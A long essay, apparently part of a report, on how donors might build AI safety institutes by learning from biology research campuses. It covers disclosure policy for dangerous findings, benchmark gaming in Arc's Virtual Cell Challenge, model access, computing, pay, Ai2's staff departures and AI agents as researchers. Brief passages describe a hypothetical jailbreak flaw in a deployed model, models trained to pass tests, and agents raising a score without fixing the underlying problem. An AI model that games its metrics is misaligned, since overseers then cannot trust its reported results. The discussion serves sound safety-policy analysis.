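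Journal review can also come too late to stop a dangerous release. Evo 2's weights had been public for about a year before Nature published the paper. The institute therefore needs its own procedure. At Janelia, a scientist who suspects that a paper could help someone cause serious harm should consult the campus's director or its chief of scientific operations before publishing. HHMI expects such cases to be very rare, but they would be common at an institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so it would be unwise to leave them all to one busy director.

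### Five things an AI institute might release

| Output | Who gains from release | Who could misuse it | Closest rule in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tools | Researchers outside frontier labs | People trying to remove a model's safeguards | Janelia's rule: share after publication, with a narrow exception |
| Evaluation methods | Other evaluators, and companies testing their own models | Companies that train models to pass the test | Develop the method on hazards that are already public |
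| Secret test questions | Anyone who wants to check the scores | Developers who train on the questions, even by accident | Keep the data in a secure system and release only results |
| Dangerous-capability results | Governments, and people preparing defences | Attackers choosing a model | Publish a summary and show the details to vetted readers |
| Flaws in a company's model | Its users, and companies with the same problem | Attackers, until the company fixes it | Delay publication for a fixed period |

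Most interpretability tools should be open, but the tools built for Evo 2 show where an exception might apply. Arc and the AI company Goodfire released an online viewer that lets anyone explore the biological patterns the model has learned. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a tool that uses the model's internal numbers to look for signs of danger in DNA from mixed samples. Its developers kept the code and data private and offered access to suitable people after a review. Both tools look inside the same model, so the case for secrecy depends on what a tool is designed to find. A general toolkit for language models should be public, but a detector that picks out a model's knowledge of nerve agents should be reviewed before release.

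For DNA screening, *Beyond sequence similarity* recommends developing tests first on hazards such as well-known toxins, because the scientific literature already describes them and the work reveals little that is new. An AI evaluator could likewise build and publish a method using a well-documented hazard, then apply it privately to worse ones. A company might still train its model to do well on the published method, so the evaluator should keep changing the questions.

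Secret test questions are unusual because they are hidden mainly to protect the measurement. A model trained on the answers will get a good score that means very little. But secrecy also stops outsiders from repeating the test, and HHMI would normally require that they be able to. The institute could let an independent auditor rerun the test in a secure system, and publish old questions once it has replaced them. It also has to keep the questions from the company whose model is being tested, which is difficult if the model runs on the company's computers. Running the model at the institute would be safest. Otherwise, the contract should forbid the company from storing the questions or training on them.

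If an institute reports that a particular model gives beginners real help with a biological weapon, governments can respond, but a would-be attacker also learns which model to try. The public report should give the general type of danger and how serious it is, without the prompts or the model's answers. The institute should report on every model it tests, including the harmless ones, in the same format. If it published only the reassuring results, readers would soon infer that the models it left out were dangerous.

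### How a staged disclosure could work

Delaying a release is most useful when the risk comes from a flaw that somebody can fix. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, use "embargo window" to mean the time between discovering a dangerous ability and making it widely available. In their main example, from cybersecurity, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave about 50 partners early access. The partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. A White House order of June 2026 then set up a voluntary channel for companies to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them.

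Trump and colleagues argue that a delay is worthwhile only if people use it to reduce the danger. They want a written reason for starting it, clear conditions for ending it and a public account of what changed. They also warn that a company could use secrecy to protect itself from competitors or legal claims.

Suppose an evaluation institute finds that a model already on sale will help users attack computer networks if they phrase the request a certain way. On the first day, a second researcher repeats the test. The institute then writes down the danger, what would count as a fix, and a deadline for publishing 45 days away.

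On day two, it sends the full details to a small security team at the company. If other companies' models have the same flaw, it tells those companies too. It gives a government testing body a summary and tells nobody else, including donors.

The company sends a repaired model on day 25. The institute tests it with the original requests and with new ones the company has not seen, since a hurried fix might block only the examples in the report. Half of the new requests still work, so the company tries again, and the second version passes on day 40.

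On day 45, the institute publishes the model's name, the flaw's severity, the dates and the results of both retests. It leaves out the wording that worked, but vetted researchers can apply to see it. Six months later, if the flaw has disappeared from other major models, the institute publishes the method without any harmful answers.

If the company had not fixed the flaw by day 45, the institute should still have published a warning, again without the wording. Only its board should be able to extend the deadline, and only once, because a company will nearly always have a plausible reason for wanting more time. The 45-day limit is a judgement, and a biological danger might need much longer. The plan also works badly for models with public weights, since the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and the institute might have to keep the method private for years.

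Before the institute has any results, the founder should decide what it releases by default and who can make exceptions. An interpretability institute should publish its tools, data and code under licences that let companies use them too, since companies build most of the models that need to become safer. It should require a review only for tools aimed at a particular hazard. An evaluation institute should publish its methods and a summary for every model it tests, keep secret the test questions it is currently using, and give companies a short, fixed time to fix flaws. At either institute, a small committee with at least one outside security expert should decide what to withhold, record its reasons and set a date to reconsider. Staff should get as much credit for withheld work as for published work, so that finding the most dangerous problems doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

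## Measuring whether an institute is worth its cost

An institute that gives its products away can count the people who take them, and a donor can learn from that count whether anybody wanted the work. The donor also needs to know what the same money would have produced elsewhere. That is much harder to find out, and none of the three campuses seems to have published such a comparison.

### What the counts measure

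Janelia has the fullest figures, from Rubin and O'Shea's 2019 review of its first 12 years. The three GCaMP papers had more than 3,600 citations, and Addgene had sent out over 4,800 copies of Janelia's GCaMP plasmids. The Bloomington stock centre had supplied 1,500 laboratories with Janelia's GAL4 flies, which let researchers switch on a gene in chosen cells. More than 900 laboratories had received Janelia's dyes, and the institute had granted over 270 licences for research or for building its instruments.

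Citations are the easiest of these measures to collect, but they depend partly on researchers' citing habits. A neuroscientist who uses GCaMP in an experiment will normally cite the paper describing it, but someone who looks up one gene in the Allen Mouse Brain Atlas may not cite the atlas. Its 2,100 citing articles therefore don't show that it was less useful than GCaMP.

Shipments are better evidence of demand, especially when laboratories reorder. Janelia had sent out about six dye samples for each laboratory on its list, so many laboratories must have reordered or wanted several dyes. But the samples were free, and some were probably never used. A more informative measure would be the number of outside groups that published a result they could not have got without the tool. Rubin and O'Shea write that thousands of laboratories use Janelia's microscopes, dyes and sensors, but they don't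 explain how they got that number.

Prizes are a poor guide to a young institute's worth because they go to individuals, often for old work. Eric Betzig's Nobel Prize, for example, was for a microscope he built before Janelia opened. The staff who screened thousands of sensors for Janelia's GENIE project are unlikely to win one.

These counts all leave out the cost. HHMI had probably spent between $1.5 billion and $2 billion on Janelia by 2019, including the building and the yearly budgets. Whether the flies, dyes and sensors were a good return depends on what else HHMI could have funded with that money.

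### The deletion test

Rubin and O'Shea wrote that they were confident Janelia passed the "deletion test", meaning it had done work that would not have happened elsewhere in the same time. This is the right test. The time limit matters because somebody would probably have invented most of Janelia's tools eventually.

Their evidence is weak. They note that many of Janelia's main achievements, such as validated tools and large collaborative projects, are in areas where HHMI's university investigators don't generally work. This shows that Janelia differed from HHMI's other big programme, but other institutes might still have done the work. The people making this argument also ran Janelia and HHMI, so they were judging their own work. In 2026 HHMI used much the same test to justify closing both of Janelia's research areas. Because the test can lead to closures, it should not depend on the judgement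 of people who have a decision to defend.

An outsider could estimate how much later a result would have arrived without an institute by checking when its nearest rival produced a similar one. Another team published a map of a fly's nervous system eight months after Janelia released its own. Without Janelia, fly researchers might have waited longer than eight months, because Janelia had been developing ways to map fly brains since 2008 and its rivals may have used some of them.

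Early outside reports don't establish whether Janelia was worth its cost. Mitchell Waldrop reported on it for Nature in 2011, when the campus was five years old. By Rubin's own forecast, that was long enough to judge its direction but not its achievements. In another early article, a writer for Virginia Living said the collaborative philosophy "seems to be paying off", citing one discovery about how nerve cells store information. Most good university departments could offer a similar example. Journalists are more independent than a campus's director, but they rarely have a comparison group.

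### The study of HHMI investigators

HHMI chose to build Janelia rather than appoint more investigators at universities, an alternative that economists have studied. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants. HHMI tolerates early failure and gives its investigators a lot of freedom. NIH grants had shorter review cycles, required scientists to say in advance what they would deliver, and were hard to renew after a failure.

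The study covered 73 investigators whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI chooses people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would have overstated the benefit of its funding. The economists therefore gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI investigators, then compared how each group's output changed after appointment.

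HHMI's investigators produced 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers that were among the most cited 1 percent. They also produced about a third more papers with fewer citations than any of their earlier ones, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks. If HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to do well anyway, the number of these poorly cited papers should not have risen.

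The study can't separate the effect of patience from that of money, because HHMI's support was also more generous. HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that didn't yet show in anyone's publications. The study is still much stronger evidence than any of the campuses has about itself.

The study supports funding people, but it is not evidence for building campuses. The investigators stayed at their own institutions, so the results don't show whether small labs, project teams or putting tool-builders next to tool-users would help. Janelia has a high standard to beat, because if the 60 extra investigators whom HHMI considered in 2001 had done as well as those in the study, they would have produced roughly twice as many top papers as comparable scientists on grants.

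### Arc's test for virtual cells

Arc has tried to measure the progress of a whole field with its Virtual Cell Challenge, a yearly contest for AI models that predict how cells respond when a gene is turned down. The institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative* cites CASP, a contest that helped drive progress in predicting the shapes of proteins, as the inspiration.

For the first contest, in 2025, Arc turned down 300 genes, one at a time, in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells and measured the activity of the other genes. Entrants received some of the results and had to predict the rest. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three measures:

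- The perturbation discrimination score checks whether the predicted effect of turning down a gene is closer to the real effect of that gene than to the effects of the others.
- The differential expression score checks how many of the genes that really changed are also in the model's prediction. If a model names too many, the scoring program keeps only those with the largest predicted changes, as *PRiMeFlow* (2026) explains.
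- Mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and measured activity of every gene.

Almost all the models did worse on mean absolute error than a baseline that just predicted the average. The scoring didn't penalize this, so the leading teams ignored that measure and worked on the other two. Entrants also discovered that exaggerating a model's predictions could raise its discrimination score. The third-placed team published an analysis of this effect and scaled its own predictions to exploit it. This was within the rules, and the team still had to predict the right genes, but part of its score came from knowing how the contest was scored.

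Arc thought it would be unfair to change the rules halfway through the competition, so it added a $100,000 Generalist Prize, won by Altos Labs, for consistent performance on seven measures. Arc had used four of those measures to show how well its own model, State, worked. An institute that both builds models and judges them should probably let someone else choose the extra measures.

Other entrants wanted bigger changes. One academic team, which came 14th with a small model that trained in minutes, complained in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* about the lack of robust, biologically meaningful measures. The company Turbine argued in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that the task was too easy and that people should judge virtual cells by how well they work in a practical application.

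Arc made the second contest much harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* describes a task in which entrants see only untreated cells and must predict what treatment does to cell types whose responses they have never seen.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | One line of embryonic stem cells | Six lines, three for the live leaderboard and three for the final |
| Training data from the same cells | Yes | None |
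| Main score | Three measures | Average of six measures |
| Teams in the final | More than 300 | 807 |
| Winner | BioMap Research | Illumina |

On the new scale, a model that predicts the average response scores 0 and a repeat of the real experiment would score 1, according to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The median team on the live leaderboard scored 0.071. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won the final with 0.4399, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). It used its own very large collection of cell experiments (Illumina, 2026). Two independent researchers calling themselves FlowState came second with 0.3348, using public data from 128 studies.

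One of the old problems partly returned, because any prediction whose error was above a fixed threshold got 0 on one of the six measures. Wang, Yuan and colleagues used AI agents to develop their entry over a month. All their early attempts scored 0 on that measure, so the agents couldn't tell whether a change had made the predictions better or worse. After a human researcher noticed this, the team started tracking the raw error and made its largest gain of the contest.

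Using new cells for the final worked well as a check on this kind of tuning. Wang, Yuan and colleagues' entry scored 0.2342 on the leaderboard cells and 0.2199 on the final ones, so most of what their system had learned carried over. Small differences in rank still mean little. Third and fourth place were about 0.002 apart, and DeepTech reports that Arc found a model's score could change by 0.004 if it generated individual cells differently but kept the same average prediction.

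### Can the models beat a simple baseline?

Biologists were already arguing about this before the first contest ended. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven AI models. In one experiment, the models had to predict the effect of turning up two genes at once. A baseline that added the known effects of each gene beat every model. For single genes that the models had not seen, no model consistently beat predicting the average response.

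The three biologists asked the models' developers to check their code, so careless use of the models is a less likely explanation. They acknowledged having only four datasets, all from cancer cells. But *Systema*, which covered ten, also found that simple averages did about as well as established methods.

Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) notes that some defenders of the models reply that these studies use badly calibrated measures. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer comparisons in which large models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". The choice of measure matters because a drug company that wants a shortlist of genes to test may not care about small errors in thousands of others.

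The results of the 2026 contest were mixed. Illumina's entry was far better than the average response. But the leading teams all started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted the results, which they could do because public data from those experiments already covered nearly all of the 300 genes. David Burke, one of Arc's AI advisers, said that the models still added little to a real measurement from another cell line. That may be too harsh on the best entries, since Wang, Yuan and colleagues scored only 0.1081 on the leaderboard when they averaged measurements from related cell lines. Still, Arc found that leading models predicted responses that were too similar across cell types, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real cells.

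Google DeepMind has since produced a model that clearly beats the average response as a predictor. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, report that CellGemma recovered 49 percent of the achievable signal across 32 tests. The average response recovered 33 percent, and the best published model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31 percent. CellGemma learns how each response differs from the average, which is the part the baseline can't predict. The researchers also used it to pick compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack, and some of the compounds worked in the laboratory. This is close to the practical test that Turbine wanted.

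Arc can fairly count the Challenge as an achievement because it gave hundreds of teams the same hard problem and its first contest showed how poor the models were. But a large number of entrants doesn't show that the contest has sped up biology, and CellGemma's developers might have built it without the contest.

### Three famous survivors

Selection bias also weakens all the evidence from these campuses, because people study them for being famous and still open. Suppose 30 donors had each founded an institute with a lot of money, patient funding and a charismatic director, and three had done well, mostly by luck. Someone who visited only those three would conclude that the money, patience and charisma had caused their success, without seeing that the other 27 institutes had them too.

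HHMI's planners made this mistake when they copied Bell Labs and the Cambridge laboratory, and anyone who now copies Janelia risks repeating it. The three campuses are also not independent examples. Rubin sits on the Allen Institute's board, and Arc's founders could study both older campuses before designing their own. Arc is only five years old, so it may be too early to call it a success.

Janelia's GENIE project shows that a small permanent team can test thousands of sensors, but one example can't show how often such teams succeed. To estimate a donor's chances, a researcher would have to list every large private institute from the same period, including those that closed, merged or became ordinary. Failed institutes are harder to study because they leave fewer papers and their founders have less reason to talk.

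### Review points and a rule for closing programmes

A new institute can do better than the three campuses by collecting the right evidence from the start, beginning with a comparison group. If ten scientists reach the final round for five posts, the donor could fund the five runners-up where they already work. Harvard Magazine reported that a Janelia group leader receives $1 million a year in research funding. Giving each runner-up the same amount would take a tenth of a $50 million budget. Ten people are too few for a reliable statistical result, but the donor should still want to know if the runners-up do just as well without a campus, and the money will have funded good research either way.

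The measures need simple baselines, as the virtual cell dispute shows. If an interpretability institute builds a deception detector, its staff should compare it with a person who just reads the model's answers, because a complicated tool that does no better is not worth maintaining. An evaluation institute should compare its warnings about a model with what users later experience. It should count false alarms as well as correct warnings, or its staff will have a reason to warn about everything.

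| Review | Evidence agreed in advance | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | A first release, and five outside groups trying it | Change the plan or the manager |
| After 3 years | Outside groups relying on the work, and beating a simple baseline with it | Continue, or give a formal warning |
| After 5 years | Outside reviewers apply the deletion test and look at the runners-up | Renew for five years, or close |

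The board should choose the reviewers and include at least one person from a rival group, who will know how soon others could do the same work. Staff may still find ways to meet a target without doing anything useful, much as entrants exploited the scoring in 2025. Reviewers could therefore pick 20 people at random from those who downloaded a tool and ask what they did with it.

A programme should close if it misses its targets at two reviews in a row, or if the five-year reviewers conclude that another group would do the work equally well within a year. The staff should then get at least 18 months of funding. Outside those reviews, the institute should close a programme only for misconduct, danger or a serious loss of income. A rule like this would have given Janelia's mouse researchers a date to prepare for, and would have required HHMI to present outside evidence before ending their work.

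Slow projects need interim targets. Under a rule that counted only finished products, Janelia would have closed its fly map project. But the team could have agreed in advance on how long its microscope should run without spoiling a sample, and reviewers could have checked its progress every year. If a team can't name a target like this, the institute should give it only a small grant until it can.

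Before she hires anyone, the founder has to decide what result would persuade her to close the institute. For an interpretability institute, that result could be that after five years outsiders still learn more about models from simpler methods than from the institute's. For an evaluation institute, it could be that companies and governments make the same decisions they would have made without its reports. She should publish the measures and the conditions for closing with the first job advertisements. Changing either should require a board vote and a public explanation, because by the third year the staff will have good reasons for wanting easier targets and she will probably sympathise with them.

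## How an AI institute differs from a biology campus

The three campuses study things that an institute with enough money can buy or grow, and a fruit fly in 2026 is much like one in 2006. The best AI models, by contrast, belong to companies, which replace them within months and hire many of the people an institute would need. AI agents can also do part of the research, which may change how many people an institute needs.

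### Who can look inside a model

A biologist can buy a mouse and study it without the breeder's permission, but nobody can buy a copy of a frontier lab's best model. The labs run these models on their own computers and never release some of them. Anyone can pay to send questions to the released ones and read the answers. That is enough for many evaluations but not for most interpretability research, because customers can't see or change the numbers inside the model.

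Some outsiders get more access than this, on terms the companies accept, though OpenAI doesn't give even its safety fellows access to its internal systems. Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview early. The federal government can get up to 30 days with a new model if the company agrees, which is long enough to run existing tests but probably too short to develop a good new one. An institute that relies on this kind of access may hesitate to publish something that could end the arrangement, even if it takes no money from the company.

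Open-weight models avoid this problem. Anyone can download one, record its internal numbers, suppress some of them and keep the same copy for years. But these models are weaker than the best closed ones. In a podcast transcribed on radio.dk, Nathan Lambert, who helped train Ai2's models until June 2026, said the best Chinese open models have been four to six months behind and the best American ones eight or nine. He added that one recent American model was only about six months behind. Lambert told Turing Post that open models would never catch up but would drive the next ten years of AI research. He was working on open models at the time, so he had a stake in the second claim but not the first.

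Along with a model's weights, Ai2 releases the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training, so researchers can investigate where a behaviour came from. Yuan He, formerly of Oxford, used Ai2's Olmo models to study how well a model learns a fact depends on how often the names in it appear in the training data. Those counts can't be made from the finished model alone. In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small models with the same basic design and training recipe. Researchers can restart from a saved copy, change the rest of the training and see what difference it makes, whereas biologists can't rerun an animal's development nearly so cleanly.

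| Kind of access | What a researcher can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | Test the answers of a released model | Can't see inside it, and the company can withdraw it |
| Early tester | Test a model before its release | The company decides whether to take part, and time is short |
| Open weights | Record and change what happens inside the model | The model is months behind the best |
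| Fully open model | Also trace behaviour back to the training | Few such models exist, and they are usually weaker still |

Open models can replace closed ones in much of interpretability research. Biologists already accept a similar substitution. Janelia mapped the fly's nervous system because it is small enough to map, and hoped that some of what it learned would apply to other brains. In both fields, the substitute may lack what researchers want to study. A small model may be too weak to plan a deception, for example, so studying it wouldn't show how a stronger model does so.

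An evaluation institute can't so easily substitute an open model for the newest one. A government that wants to know whether the newest model helps people make weapons can't find out from results on last spring's open model. But open models need testing too, arguably more urgently, since nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. An institute with no company agreements could still do that work well.

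### Computing

AI researchers need large amounts of computing all the time, and their chips become outdated quickly, whereas a biology campus can use a microscope for years. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chip company Nvidia announced $152 million for an Ai2 project to build open models for scientists. NSF is giving $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The funding will last five years, and most of it will pay for computing, according to GeekWire. This one project will receive an average of about $30 million a year, nearly a quarter of Janelia's yearly budget. By comparison, Janelia's map of half a fly brain cost at least $40 million over 12 years.

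Ai2 waited nine months after the award for its new cluster near Austin, which it switched on in May 2026. It expected its first major model about 18 months into the project, which would be early 2027.

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82 percent of the effort of training a model goes into exploratory work rather than the final version. A founder who budgeted only for the final version would then need five to six times as much. Ai2 has an interest in a high number, because it uses the figure to argue that laboratories should publish their experiments so that others don't have to repeat them. Still, anyone who has done research will find it believable that most of the effort went into work that isn't part of the final product.

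The best reply is that a safety institute doesn't have to train large models. An interpretability team mostly runs existing models, and Olmicro's largest has only 2.7 billion parameters, or weights, which is tiny by current standards. Evaluators also run existing models, though a test in which an agent works for hours costs much more than a set of short questions. Either kind of institute would need far less computing than Ai2 does, but computing would still be a regular cost that none of the three campuses faced when it started.

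Companies sometimes provide part of their support in kind. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change. This seems harmless for climate research, but an institute that planned to evaluate Google's models would have to be more careful about accepting such support, for the same reasons that donations from frontier-lab shareholders are awkward.

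### Pay

Even nonprofits pay AI researchers more than biologists. Ai2 advertises a postdoc, *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, at $159,650 for someone who will apply language models to brain-cell data in collaboration with its Seattle neighbour, the Allen Institute. The Allen Institute's fellowship for people with quantitative PhDs who want to study the brain starts at $106,780. The two jobs call for similar people, but Ai2 pays about 50 percent more.

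More senior posts at Ai2 pay up to about $250,000 before bonuses. The base salary is $159,840 to $239,760 for the *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics* and $166,000 to $250,000 for the *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*. These are good salaries by the standards of a university or a biology campus.

Frontier labs can pay people in shares as well as salaries, and a nonprofit has no shares to offer. The shares that Anthropic's employees have pledged to give away would alone fund Ai2 at its 2024 spending level for more than 150 years. A nonprofit couldn't realistically raise salaries enough to close a gap like that.

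The same windfall could eventually help nonprofits recruit. Once Anthropic's employees can sell most of their shares next spring, those who have become rich may mind a salary of $200,000 much less. But an institute would have to ask any of them who would be judging Anthropic's models to sell their remaining shares, and some would refuse. It would also struggle to attract people who joined a lab too late to get rich, or who never worked at one and have a mortgage to pay.

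### What happened at Ai2

Ai2 is the closest there has been to a real test of a large, donor-funded AI institute. Paul Allen founded it in 2014 and paid for it through his company, Vulcan. His estate later took over the funding, and the Fund for Science and Technology is now the main backer. By early 2026 Ai2 had about 200 staff and had become known for Olmo, its family of fully open language models.

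On 12 March Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving after more than two and a half years. Its chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, was also leaving. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, where companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donations. He and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months. All programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded, which Farhadi had wanted to arrange before he left.

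Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi and Lebrecht, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led development of Molmo, Ai2's models for images and text. By May GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. They had joined a group that builds advanced models under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

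Money may have influenced the departures in another way. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with funding based on proposals from Ai2. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building general models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies. The spokesperson did not quite deny the account, and the reply would have done little to reassure researchers who build general models.

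Lambert's account suggests that the uncertainty harmed the institute's work before anyone left. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he recalls that it was clear after the release of Olmo 3 that changes were coming, and that he never got another big project going on post-training, the later stages of training that make a model useful. He left in June.

Ai2 replied that it had seen "a small number of departures" and that its mission hadn't changed. But the number of departures is a poor measure of an institute's loss when a small group holds most of the knowledge behind its best-known product. Ai2 lost ten people out of 200, or 5 percent, and a comparable loss at Janelia would be Loren Looger and the whole GENIE team leaving for the same company within a few months.

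Despite its losses in the spring, Ai2 has continued much of its work and still produces open models and tools. Noah Smith stayed to lead the $152 million project, and the new cluster came online in the same week that Ai2 set out its plans. Iz Beltagy, who was on the original Olmo team, returned. Over the autumn, Ai2 released new software for training large models and published research in Nature on models that read text as raw bytes. It started the climate project with Google in November and released Olmicro at the end of that month.

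Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive, a role he also held in 2022. In an interview that Ai2 (2026) published in May, he listed the priorities as understanding how models behave and making them more reliable, AI for scientific discovery, robotics and the environment. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai* still described him as interim chief executive in late August, more than five months after Farhadi left. Hilf wants a successor with scientific depth, experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and admits that few people have all three.

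The departures probably had several causes, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. Hilf's explanation applies mainly to people who want to train enormous models. A safety institute can avoid that competition by not training such models, but it still has to compete with frontier labs for good interpretability researchers and evaluators. Microsoft wanted the Ai2 group partly for its skill at training models efficiently, which the group had developed by working with less money than its rivals.

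The timing of the funding also looks important. When Farhadi left, Ai2's programmes had less than ten months of secure funding left, whereas Arc promises its Core Investigators eight years. Hajishirzi left even though she was one of the lead investigators on a five-year grant, but that grant mostly bought computing, so it may have given her little reason to stay. If Ai2 has to win its core funding one proposal at a time, its scientists will face much the same problem that the founders of all three campuses were trying to escape. Clark says Ai2's advantage is the freedom to work on problems that need sustained attention, but that freedom depends on who funds the institute and for how long.

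### Slow research on fast-changing models

Even the quicker biology projects took about three years. If a founder began a project of that length using today's best open AI model, the model would be obsolete by the end. For example, one of Ai2's recent Molmo models has 8 billion parameters and beats the original 72-billion-parameter model on several important tests.

AI models change in design as well as ability. Pythia, a set of models built for researchers, came out in 2023. By November 2026, Ai2 thought language models had changed so much that researchers needed a replacement. That replacement, Olmicro, uses a hybrid design. Pythia was the closest thing the field had to a standard laboratory animal, and it was useful in that role for about three years, roughly as long as the Allen Institute needed to map the mouse brain. A tool for looking inside one kind of model may need rebuilding for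 the next, whereas a GCaMP sensor keeps working in mice because their basic biology stays the same.

This is a serious problem for a catalogue and a smaller one for research on how neural networks behave in general. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, is now doing that general research. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) explains why he has gone back to run the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit.

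The centre aims to explain why a trained network behaves as it does, predict from that explanation what it will do in new situations, and use those predictions to train it better. To illustrate what is missing, Christiano imagines giving GPT-5.6 randomly generated maths problems. Running the model shows how often it gets them right, but nobody can work this out by analysing how it calculates. Physicists can eventually do something like this for billiard balls bouncing around a table.

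Christiano describes this as two bets. The first is that a good explanation always exists, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance of reaching the centre's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work unnecessary at about 10 percent. But if the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the centre will know within 6 to 12 months.

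Rubin allowed five years for a similar judgement at Janelia. Christiano's group may learn faster because it has made a fairly specific claim and doesn't need to build a microscope or breed animals to test it. His estimate, like Rubin's, is a forecast by the person in charge, and it covers only failure. If the early results are good, the centre could still need years to find out whether its methods work on a model people use.

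He also responds to the worry that slow research will be obsolete by the time it is finished. In 2016 he described how powerful AI might work, based on neural networks, and he thinks the description fits the AI of 2026 well. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be no larger than those of the past decade, and perhaps smaller. He may be judging his own prediction too generously. But if he is right, a general method for explaining networks could remain useful through many generations of models, even though an account of any single model would not. How fast the institute's research needs to be therefore depends a lot on what it chooses to study, and a three-year project is much more worthwhile if its result will apply to models that don't exist yet.

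### AI agents as researchers

The Alignment Research Center is hiring an "automation lead" to let AI do as much of the centre's technical work as possible, as soon as possible. The job includes building software, organising how the researchers use AI, and securing access to models and computing. None of the three biology campuses started with a similar role.

Recent studies suggest the job is worth having. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

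*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) examines the choice of experiments in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended tasks and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

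Models do much worse at judging proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that humans would agree about 77 percent of the time, and guessing would score 50 percent. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, luck could easily move a score by five points, so these results don't show that models are getting worse, but they give a founder little reason to let a model choose her research programme.

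Feedback probably explains the difference between these results. An agent trying to make a model less sycophantic can measure the sycophancy, change something and measure it again. A proposal offers nothing to measure until somebody has done the research. The experts in *TASTE* could also be wrong, and a model that disagreed with them might occasionally have the better idea, though it will take some time to find out.

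This suggests that agents will replace more of a project team's work than a lab head's. Testing hundreds of variants of a deception detector is the kind of repetitive, measurable job that agents now do well. A project team that would need six people without agents might need three with them. At the midpoint of Ai2's advertised salary range for a technical manager, employing three fewer people would save about $600,000 a year in base salaries, though the institute would have to spend some of that on running the agents.

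The remaining people would have to do more checking. An agent that works towards a score may raise it without fixing the problem, much as entrants in Arc's Virtual Cell Challenge did. Christiano expects that AI's conceptual research and strategic decisions may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, which would give people even more to check. An institute that cut its junior posts to save money might also have nobody experienced enough to do this checking five years later.

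Evaluators also depend on suppliers whose products they are testing, which is rarely a problem for a biology campus. The best agents run on frontier labs' models, so an institute could end up using Claude to design and grade tests of Claude. It should have people, or at least another company's model, check the most important results.

Biologists are also starting to use agents, so this difference between the two kinds of institute is smaller than it looks. Goldman reported that HHMI and the Allen Institute were using Claude-based agents for analysis, annotation and coordination. The Allen Institute plans to build agents to describe and catalogue data, analyse it, design DNA and classify brain cells. It said in a partnership announcement that agents will cut some work from months to hours. This has not yet been measured, but it is a reasonable hope for some tasks, such as the checking and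 labelling of cells that slows work on the fly brain maps.

AI agents can't make cells grow or mice age faster, so a biologist who gets her analysis back in an hour may still wait months for the next batch of data. In AI research, the whole experiment can happen on a computer, so an agent can try something, see the result and try again overnight. An AI institute should therefore be able to do more with fewer people than a biology campus. It may not be cheaper to run, because the agents will always be able to use more computing than the institute can afford.

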